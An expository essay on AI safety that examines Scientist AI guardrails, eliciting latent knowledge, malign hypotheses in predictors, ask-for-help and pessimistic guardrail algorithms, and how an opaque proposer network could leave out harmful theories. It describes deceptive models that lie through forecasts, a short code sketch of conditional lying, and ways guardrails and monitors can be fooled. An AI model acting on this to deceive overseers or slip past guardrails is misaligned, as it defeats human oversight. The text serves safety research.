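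### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

The variable "the drug works" could have the wrong meaning. Suppose a company has falsified a trial so well that no reviewer would notice, but the system has detected the fraud from other data. A truthful reporter would answer from what the system has inferred. A human imitator would say that the drug works, because a careful person would believe it. The two agree whenever people are right, but where people are fooled and also supply the training answers, the imitator fits those answers better. The problem of getting the truthful reporter is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues described it in 2021.

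Bengio proposes a partial way round it. The network learns from statements known to be true or false, and classifies new ones as true, false or unknown. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the worst error it can make is to answer "unknown" when it has learned enough to classify the statement, so people can trust it when it answers "true" or "false". Future harm is uncertain, but the statement that its posterior probability is between 0.9 and 0.95 is either true or false. A guardrail can have the network classify such statements, and block any action unless the network confidently places the probability of harm below a set limit.

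This would be enough for a guardrail if it worked, but the argument concerns the limit of infinite data and computation. It also assumes that the network extends "true" correctly from statements people can verify to those they can't, which is the point in dispute. When somebody asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of unobserved variables could drift, and suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's. That check would be weakest against drift towards what people would say, because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

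Bengio and colleagues reply that a network uncertain about a statement's meaning should spread its probability over the possible readings, which would make the guardrail stricter. This helps only if the network still assigns some probability to the right reading.

### Whether a time penalty favours the truthful reporter

Christiano and colleagues suggested that penalising computation might select the truthful reporter. The imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning about all the evidence to answer even one question, while the truthful reporter can look up what the system has already computed. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger calls this argument fragile. It holds only if human reasoning is so hard to simulate that the imitator makes mistakes in training or spends a lot of computation avoiding them. The truthful reporter may also need a much longer description, because it has to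 translate the system's concepts into human ones.

Suppose the truthful reporter takes 5,000 bits and 100 steps per answer, and the imitator takes 2,000 bits and 50,000 steps. The truthful reporter scores better than the imitator at any penalty above about 0.06 bits per step. A million-bit lookup table that answers in 20 steps would score better than the truthful reporter only above about 12,000 bits per step, so a wide range of penalties selects the truthful reporter. But if translating the concepts takes two million bits, the table is both shorter and faster than the truthful reporter, so no penalty strength selects the truthful reporter. Hubinger reports finding many additions to a simplicity prior that help the truthful reporter more than the imitator, but none that works without the simplicity prior, so they can all fail if the translation is long enough.

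## Whether a model of human data can exclude malign agents

Designers would like a theory format to leave malign hypotheses out altogether. A short argument suggests that this is impossible when the data come from people:

1. People plan, so data about them record the results of planning.
2. A class of hypotheses that explains such data well must therefore include descriptions of planners.
3. A language that can describe a planner with one goal can describe the same planner with another.
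4. So the class includes planners whose goals are served by false forecasts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) makes the related point that any trained system that is expressive enough could in principle develop a search for good plans. But a hypothesis in the class may have little weight, and even one with some weight may not change any decision.

### Whether human data require planners

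The obvious way to resist the argument is to use shallow statistical models, which record what people usually do but not why. These models are enough for some tasks. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, and contrasts it with human survival on the savanna, which seems to have benefited from planning.

Suppose a commuter takes the 8:10 train. A model of the commuter's habits needs a separate rule for each kind of disturbance, such as a strike, a flood or a dentist's appointment. If each rule takes 50 bits, and describing a planner who wants to be at work by nine takes 2,000, the planner is the shorter theory once there are more than 40 kinds of disturbance. The planner theory also covers disturbances that haven't happened yet.

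Large datasets make planners even harder to avoid, because small improvements across many forecasts soon outweigh the penalty for a longer theory. A designer could insist on a shallow model that contains no agents, such as a table of word-pair frequencies, but it would predict badly when somebody does something for the first time, which is when a guardrail matters most.

A better objection, from Cohen and Hutter (2025) in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, is that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily, so a model of human data doesn't need a planner that considers every possible means to its end. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and a system that did so would be a poor imitation of one. This is a good reason to expect the leading hypotheses to describe ordinary planners, but the class still contains stronger ones. The eight-move planner shown earlier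 can be made to look further ahead by changing one number. Only a limit on computation would exclude the stronger version, since each extra move multiplies the work by 20.

### Whether a format can fix the goals

That planner's goal is a function called `score`, which anyone can replace. A format could instead offer a list of approved goals, such as earning money or staying healthy. But the list would have to include fraud and revenge, because some people pursue them and a theory without them would predict those people badly.

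A list of goals also constrains behaviour only if the format fixes how agents plan. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour does not uniquely determine a goal and a method of planning. For example, a nurse who wants patients to recover but always picks the worst means behaves exactly like a competent poisoner. Allowing only rational planners would rule this out, but people plan irrationally in systematic ways, so theories need some freedom to describe irrational planning. That freedom can let the forbidden goals back in.

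Still, a planner with a bad goal isn't necessarily malign, and neither is the dishonest bookkeeper in a theory of a company's accounts. Cohen and Hutter explain the difference using a planning routine, which takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the actions are keystrokes, the routine returns a list of keystrokes, but nobody presses the keys. A planner is malign only if its actions are the system's own forecasts and its model covers what people do after reading them.

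The argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the language can also connect a planner to the forecasts. Any general-purpose language can:

```
def malign(question):
    if worth_lying(question):
        return plan(goal, actions=forecasts, effects=world)
    return honest(question)
```

A causal graph could forbid this by allowing arrows from an agent's goals only to that agent's own acts. That would defeat the argument as stated, but the protection depends on the variables being labelled correctly, which we can't confirm from the data.

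### Membership, weight and influence

The program above contains the whole honest hypothesis. If the honest hypothesis already includes a planner and a world model, the malign variant needs to add only a test for when to lie, a goal, and the connection to the forecasts. If these take 20, 20 and 10 bits, the variant is 50 bits longer than the honest hypothesis. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, suggests that a short piece of added code might turn any hypothesis malign in this way.

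The variant is therefore in the class, and its weight is 2^−50 (about 9 × 10^−16) times that of the honest hypothesis. Data can't change this ratio until the variant lies, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

With so little weight, the variant moves the average by less than one part in a quadrillion, even if it disagrees completely with the honest hypothesis about whether a machine is safe. A million such variants, all giving the same false answer on the same occasion, would move it by about a billionth.

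The variant can still dominate the answer to an unusual question, but only if it assigns the question's assumptions more than 2^50 times the probability that the honest hypothesis does. It can also have a large effect on a system that multiplies probabilities by stakes. If the variant predicts that some action will save 10^20 lives, the prediction counts as about 89,000 lives saved even at a weight of 2^−50. A guardrail that only compares the probability of harm with a threshold is unaffected by such stakes, but it is still vulnerable to unusual questions.

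If the malign hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with a 50-bit lead, and the system's forecasts are essentially those of the malign hypothesis. Each time the malign hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of 0.1% when the honest one gives it 99%, it loses about ten bits of that lead. It can therefore make about five such false forecasts before the honest hypothesis draws level.

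The construction shows only that some malign hypothesis is at most 50 bits longer. Other malign hypotheses could be much shorter, but people disagree about this. A malign hypothesis has to describe goals, planning and the training process as well as the world. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that this may not make it longer, because any good hypothesis about people already describes goals and planning, and one rich enough to predict text may cover the training process too. The post's writer knows of no way to prove that malign hypotheses must be longer. With such a proof, designers could avoid them by picking the shortest hypothesis that fits the data.

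Cohen and Hutter expect a real difference in length. An agent inside a predictor has only ever seen its choices affect the computation around it. To plan for effects outside that computation, it needs a model of how its outputs would change the world, including outputs it has never given. Knowing how the Earth works doesn't provide this model, so it takes extra bits. The example above allowed ten bits for it, but nobody has a real estimate.

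Cohen has also argued that a malign model must work out the truth before deciding whether to lie, so the part that works out the truth should be a shorter model on its own. Christiano replied that this part can be longer than the whole model, just as a short program can write a long one and then run it.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

If designers can't exclude malign hypotheses, they can try to make them harmless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that learns to act as a particular person would and asks that person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. At each step, the system does the following:

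1. It weights its hypotheses about the person by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the person chose the action.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with the probability left over it asks the person to choose.

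In the example of the machine that may be unsafe, the honest hypothesis assigns "yes" a probability of 1% and the malign one assigns it 99%. The lowest probability for each answer is 1%, so the system answers by itself 2% of the time and asks 98% of the time. This holds even if the malign hypothesis has far more weight, as long as the honest one stays on the list.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the system's own chance of taking an action can't exceed the person's. Even counting the times the person acts on request, an action the person would take 1% of the time happens less than 2% of the time. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls this general approach the consensus algorithm. A malign hypothesis can agree with the true one or block an answer, but it can't control the output.

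Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever dropping off the list is at most α/w. They also limit how often the system asks. If there are A possible actions, the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this is finite, the probability of asking must eventually approach zero. But the limit is very loose. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true hypothesis stays on the list with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit is about 5 × 10^19. At a billion steps a second, the system could ask at every step for 1,500 years without exceeding the limit. Since α has to be smaller than w, each extra bit in the true hypothesis's description multiplies the limit by about 16.

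In a simulated test, the system did much better than the theorem guarantees. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The class contained 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the system asked the agent about an average of 487 of the roughly 12,300 client requests per run, and no client left. The theorem's limit on the number of times it would ask in this test is about 2 × 10^50. However, none of the hypotheses was malign, so ordinary data could quickly rule out the wrong ones.

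The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the result, Cohen says imitation avoids one common obstacle to meeting this assumption, because the system can be bigger than the person it models. But designers must set α below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it.

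### The price of asking

Christiano's comments on the announcement concern how many queries this safety would require. In a simplified version of his example, each of a million malign hypotheses gives a false prediction for a different decision. Some hypothesis therefore disagrees with the rest at each of those decisions, and the system has to make a million queries. Cohen agreed that such cases are possible but thought them unrealistic, because ordinary observations would usually remove a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once. The number of queries then depends on the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one.

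In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule with a better limit, for yes-or-no predictions that involve no chance. Let ε be the most that all the malign hypotheses together can weigh in the prior, and δ the least that the true one can weigh. The system discards every hypothesis lighter than δ. It then answers only if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other answer. The number of times it asks is about

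log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

At first, each request for help removes about half the remaining weight. Once only about ε of the weight is left, at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain, and each further request removes at least one of them.

If the malign hypotheses weigh a thousandth as much as the true one, ε/δ is negligible. If they weigh a thousand times as much, the system makes about a thousand more requests, which people could manage. A 50-bit lead for the malign hypotheses would mean about 10^15 requests. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He pointed out that 100 bits is a tiny fraction of a trillion-bit model, and that it would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign models were within 100 bits of each other in length.

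Christiano also worried about competitiveness. Training a neural network resembles a search for one good hypothesis, and an efficient system would probably run that one most of the time. A system that looks for disagreement has to run every hypothesis that might be the honest one, which he expected to multiply the computation per answer by about ε/δ. Even at a ratio of 1,000, the system would need about 1,000 times as much computation as a rival that trusts a single network, and few developers would accept that. Waiting for a person to respond could also be dangerous if many careful systems stopped to ask at once.

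A version that needs less compute would train, say, 100 networks from different random starts and ask for help when their outputs differ. But if all 100 learned to deceive on the same occasions and in the same way, their outputs would match and the check would miss the deception.

### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) applies the idea to guardrails. Its guardrail selects plausible theories by the same α rule, but uses the highest estimate of harm among them instead of the average. If α is less than 1% of the true theory's prior weight, there is at least a 99% chance that the guardrail never underestimates the risk the true theory predicts.

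In the machine example, a guardrail that averaged let the machine run once the malign theory was five bits shorter than the honest one. With α at 0.001, the pessimistic guardrail still blocks the machine when the malign theory is nine bits shorter, because the honest theory has 0.2% of the weight and stays on the list. It would need an α below about 9 × 10^−16 to block the machine when the malign theory is 50 bits shorter.

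Such a small α admits many far-fetched theories, any of which can block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a moderate α, it performed much like a guardrail that averages. A malign theory on the list couldn't get a dangerous action approved, but it could block every action except the one it preferred, leaving that one available if it was safe according to the honest theory.

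The rule is more clearly useful for theories that past data can't tell apart. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record harm. They agree until somebody tampers with the sensors. Under the α rule, both are likely to stay on the list until then, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

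### Making an agent wary of anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns the expressive power of the class into an advantage. Its agent seeks reward using the universal prior. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A trusted mentor, either a person or another AI, takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below.

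For every hypothesis that fits the past, the class also contains a variant that predicts a reward of −L forever once some event E happens. Nothing in the data counts against the variant before E happens. If E is simple to describe and L is large enough, these variants together have enough weight to make the agent hand over control. Malign hypotheses have such variants too, so this protection doesn't depend on the honest hypothesis being the most probable.

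Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never brings about E before a mentor does, provided L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the number of bits needed to write a program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The expected number of steps at which the agent hands over for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. An extra bit in the description of the true hypothesis now adds a fixed amount to the limit instead of multiplying it by 16.

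The difficulty is that L has to be very large. If a program that recognises some disaster takes 100 bits, L must be at least about 10^30 even without the constant, and the limit on handovers is also above 10^30. This limit therefore still grows exponentially, but with the description length of the disaster instead of that of the true hypothesis.

The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything easily described that its mentors have never achieved. Nobody can compute its decisions exactly, because they depend on the universal prior. The agent might build a successor without this restriction, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

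## Readable theories proposed and scored by opaque networks

A theory format limits what a theory may look like, but not the neural network that writes the theories or the one that estimates how well they fit the data. Scientist AI needs networks for both jobs because there are far too many possible theories to list, and most would take too long to score exactly. A system could therefore write only short, readable causal graphs and still mislead people by its choice of graphs or the weight it gives them.

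### How the two networks depend on each other

In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, one network proposes theories and should produce each in proportion to its posterior weight. That weight depends partly on the theory's likelihood, the probability it gives to the data, which the inference network may have to estimate. But the inference network learns largely from synthetic examples, which the system generates from theories that already have weight.

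This is circular, because the inference network's estimates affect which theories the system proposes, and those theories supply the examples that train the network. Suppose two theories fit the data, and the correct posterior weights are 0.6 for theory A and 0.4 for theory B. B should supply 400,000 of every million synthetic examples. If the network's estimate of B's likelihood is 100 times too low, B's weight falls to about 0.0066 and it supplies only about 6,600. The network then trains on few examples from B, so it is less likely to correct the estimate.

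The circularity can be broken because B's likelihood depends only on B and the data. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate it from B's probability tables without using the network. Training would also leave both networks unchanged if they were exactly right, but it might do the same when they are wrong if each is tested only against the other's output.

### Training a network to sample theories

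Bengio and colleagues suggest proposing theories with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, the kind of network that Deleu and colleagues trained to build causal graphs one arrow at a time. It learns to produce each theory T with a probability proportional to a number called its reward:

R(T) = prior of T × likelihood of T

Nobody knows the sum of all the rewards, so the network learns an estimate of it, Z, along with the probabilities of its steps. It also has to allow for the fact that several paths can lead to the same theory, since it can add the same arrows in different orders. Each theory's reward is therefore divided among the paths that lead to it, in shares that add up to 1. For a path τ that ends at theory T, one standard training loss, called trajectory balance, is

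loss(τ) = [ln( Z × F(τ) / (R(T) × S(τ)) )]²

Here F(τ) is the probability that the network takes the path, and S(τ) is the path's share of the reward.

If the loss is zero on every path, then Z × F(τ) = R(T) × S(τ) on every path. Summing over all the paths to T gives Z × P(T) = R(T), where P(T) is the probability that the network produces T. Summing that over all theories shows that Z is the total reward, because the probabilities add up to 1. So P(T) is T's share of the total reward, which is its posterior weight.

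Suppose theory A has a reward of 0.006, theory B has a reward of 0.004, and all other theories have negligible rewards. A contains two arrows, which the network can add in either order, and B contains one different arrow. If A's two paths have equal shares, the loss is zero when Z is 0.01 and the network takes each path to A with probability 0.3 and the path to B with probability 0.4.

Real training never brings the loss to exactly zero. If the loss were at most 0.01 on every path, each theory's probability would be within about 22% of its correct value. But training measures the loss only on the paths it tries. Suppose the network nearly always builds A, builds B one time in a billion, and has learned a Z of 0.006. The loss is then almost zero on the paths to A and about 413 on the path to B. If training follows the network's own choices, the average loss is still only about 0.0000004.

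Trajectory balance also works on paths the network would rarely choose, so designers can make the network explore. Bengio and colleagues compare this to searching for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. Exploring also doesn't correct errors in the rewards. If the inference network makes B's reward 100 times too low, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will produce B 0.7% of the time.

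### A theory that the system never proposes

Now suppose somebody asks whether an action will cause harm. Theory A gives harm a probability of 0.01 and theory B gives it 0.9. The correct estimate is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.37

| What goes wrong | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| B's estimated likelihood is 100 times too low | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
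| The system never proposes B | 100% | none | 1% |

A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action in both faulty cases. If B's likelihood is wrong, an auditor can find the error by recalculating it. If B is missing, the remaining theories are all readable and accurately scored. A contains no error, so reading it line by line won't reveal the fault.

Restricted formats and named agent variables don't help here, because they apply only to theories the system has written down. The pessimistic guardrail described earlier uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, so B would lead it to block the action, but only if B were on its list.

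### Whether only the estimator has to be neutral

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the system's argument generator can be misleading or even self-serving, as long as a neutral estimator judges the results. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

The comparison works better for false arguments than for missing ones. One plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to show that an action may be dangerous, but no single theory can show that the action is safe, because that depends on no plausible theory predicting harm.

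The newer version of the design has a partial answer to this. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer only proposes statements, and the main network, called the Predictor, judges how likely they are. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "theory A is correct", and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.6. The Predictor must then also estimate the chance of harm if A is wrong. If it answers 0.9, the average is still 0.37, although nobody has mentioned B. For any statement S, a Predictor Q whose probabilities are consistent satisfies

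Q(Y | X) = Q(S | X) × Q(Y | X, S) + Q(not S | X) × Q(Y | X, not S)

The choice of statements therefore can't change its answer.

However, the system has an Explainer because the Predictor can't work everything out in one step. If training never led the Predictor to anything like B, it might estimate a 5% chance of harm if A is wrong, and the average would be 2.6%. The gap would then be in the Predictor's weights, where it is harder to find than in a list of theories.

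Real networks also give somewhat inconsistent probabilities, so the answer will depend a little on which statements the Explainer picks. If this makes the log-odds of harm vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, an Explainer that picks the most reassuring of 1,000 sets of statements would typically lower the estimate from 37% to about 10%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes a similar danger when developers train an agent and its guardrail separately. A clever enough agent could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training.

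### Innocent gaps and deliberate ones

A system can miss a theory without any deception, because the theory takes many steps to build or because the proposer favours familiar ideas. The second is a particular risk in Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model to generate hypotheses. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is given the path of an orbiting body and answers that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The model may have worked this out from the path, or recognised the situation and recalled Newton's law. The paper's test pairs each familiar world with a slightly altered one where recalling the famous answer no longer works. It then checks the model's equation on new data and against the true law. Good predictions alone don't show that a model has found the right law, because two laws can give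 similar predictions over a limited range.

The training objective could also cause gaps. Bengio and colleagues propose training the short-term guardrail to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about a statement. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 0.95 bits for a 37% chance of harm and only 0.08 bits for a 1% chance. An objective that rewarded each explanation for making the answer more certain would therefore favour explanations that mention A and leave out B. The designers would have to reward the accuracy of the whole average instead.

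A deceptive proposer would leave out B because B would block an action that served its goal. One such omission would be indistinguishable from an innocent mistake, but a pattern might emerge over many cases. Suppose researchers calculate exact answers for a set of problems and find that the system missed 20 theories. If the omissions had nothing to do with harm, about half of the missing theories would have raised the estimate of harm, and the chance that 19 or more would have done so is about one in 50,000.

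Such a result would be strong evidence of bias, but not of deception. People write little about kinds of harm that have never happened, so a proposer trained on their writing might neglect those theories without being deceptive. A deceptive proposer that recognised the test, meanwhile, would leave nothing out, so the researchers would find no pattern.

### Exact answers on small problems

For problems with few variables, researchers can score every possible theory and compare the results with the system's, as Deleu and colleagues did for graphs on five variables. The comparison reveals missing theories and wrong likelihoods. But there are 1.1 billion graphs on seven variables and about 4 × 10^18 on ten, so exact answers are available only for small problems, even with methods more efficient than listing every graph.

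Good results on small problems don't guarantee good results on large ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories that covered narrow fields and were short enough for a fairly small network to write. A deceptive network could also behave well whenever a problem is small enough for people to check.

On small problems, researchers can detect that a theory is missing without thinking of it themselves, by calculating the true sum of the rewards and comparing it with the network's estimate Z. When the network never proposes B, Z settles at 0.006 while the true sum is 0.01, which shows that 40% of the posterior weight is missing. This check isn't available for theories of the whole world, because nobody can calculate the true sum.

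On larger problems, researchers can sometimes still calculate one theory's likelihood by running a slow simulation. This would reveal that a scorer had undervalued B, but only after somebody had proposed B.

### Several proposers

Designers could train several proposers separately and pool their theories. If the scoring is accurate, the estimate rises to 37% once any one proposer finds B. A poor proposer does little damage, because its bad theories get little weight.

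If ten proposers each had an independent 10% chance of missing B, the chance that all ten missed it would be one in ten billion. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the same figures for ten safety techniques and point out that if the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%. The figure for proposers is probably somewhere in between. If there is a 5% chance that something makes all of them miss B, such as a gap in the text they all learned from, adding more proposers cannot bring the risk below 5%.

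The overlap between two proposers' theories gives a rough idea of how many they have missed. Suppose each finds 80 theories, 64 of them the same. The second proposer found 80% of the first one's theories, so if they search independently, it probably finds about 80% of all theories, and there are about 100 in total. Together they have found 96, so about four are missing. But if there are another 50 theories that neither can find, the overlap is the same and the estimate is still four. Deceptive proposers with the same goal would likewise omit the same theories.

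Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, including Scientist AI, and tentatively conclude that many of them can fail for the same reasons. They argue that a technique is especially valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. By the same reasoning, designers should vary the proposers' data, architecture and objectives, not only their random starting weights. One proposer could search only for plausible theories that predict harm. This would resemble AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

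*AI Safety* (2026) applies the principle to the whole system. It supports Scientist AI as a source of more trustworthy predictions, but calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. Controls that don't rely on the system's theories could limit a harm that none of the theories predicted.

### Theories that people supply

Bengio and colleagues also propose giving the system every existing scientific theory to score. They say only that this would stop the system from overlooking theories people have already thought of. If B is one of those theories, the estimate of harm rises to 37%. Training the GFlowNet on the path to B would also expose the loss of 413 it had avoided. Including existing theories helps with familiar dangers, but when an AI proposes something new, there may be no human theory about it.

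The system must consider whether each reported claim is true, which provides a narrower form of this check. This stops the Explainer from ignoring a danger that the question reports someone describing, but not one that nobody has described.

A theory written by people may also get too little weight because they didn't write it as briefly as possible. If their version of B is ten bits longer than the shortest one, its prior is 1,024 times smaller. The estimate of harm then rises only from 1% to 1.1%, even though B is now on the list and the scoring is accurate. People could ask a network to find a shorter version, but then they would again be relying on an opaque network.

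### Error bounds

Bengio and colleagues propose blocking more actions when an estimate is uncertain, which depends on finding a reliable range around the estimate. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could reject a question if it had little confidence in its answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests basing the decision on the top of the range and letting the system approve, refuse or defer.

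These rules work only if the range allows for missing theories. Suppose the missing theories have a total posterior weight of m, and nobody knows what they predict. If A is the only theory on view, the chance of harm could be anywhere from

0.01 × (1 − m) to 0.01 × (1 − m) + m

With m at 0.4, the range is 0.6% to 40.6%, which includes the correct answer. The guardrail could approve the action under a 5% limit only if m were known to be at most about 0.04.

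The usual statistical methods can't establish this. If the system draws 100 theories and every one is A, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that all other theories together have less than 3% of the weight. But the calculation assumes that the system draws theories in proportion to their posterior weights, which is the point in doubt. Comparing the drawn theories' predictions doesn't help either, because they are all 1% and so show no spread.

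For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, which would let the guardrail adjust its threshold. The estimator could learn to recognise the kinds of question the Predictor had got wrong before. It would be least reliable for kinds of error not yet discovered.

### Whether training would penalise the omission

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the training loss to penalise a hidden agent whose answers depart from the posterior. Omitting B is such a departure, and answering 1% when the posterior probability is 37% adds about 1.5 bits of loss on that question. But nobody can measure this loss directly, because the posterior is unknown. Developers have to train on a loss they can calculate, such as trajectory balance, which is almost zero in the example. Training therefore penalises the omission of a theory only if a path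 leading to that theory is tried during training.

The formal safety case also does not cover every omission. LawZero says that it excludes one-off honest mistakes, which would include innocently missing B on a single important question.

Bengio's argument that such a system would at worst withhold what it knows doesn't cover this case either. When the system leaves out B, it reports a 1% chance of harm, which is confident and wrong.

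One remedy is to reserve some weight for theories the system hasn't found. If it reserved 10% and assumed a 50% probability of harm under those theories, its estimate in the example would be 5.9%, and the guardrail would block the action. But the reserve alone adds five percentage points to every estimate, so under a 5% limit the guardrail would also block almost every harmless action. To avoid this, the system would have to reserve more weight for questions where it was likely to have missed a theory, and it would need a reliable way to recognise those questions.
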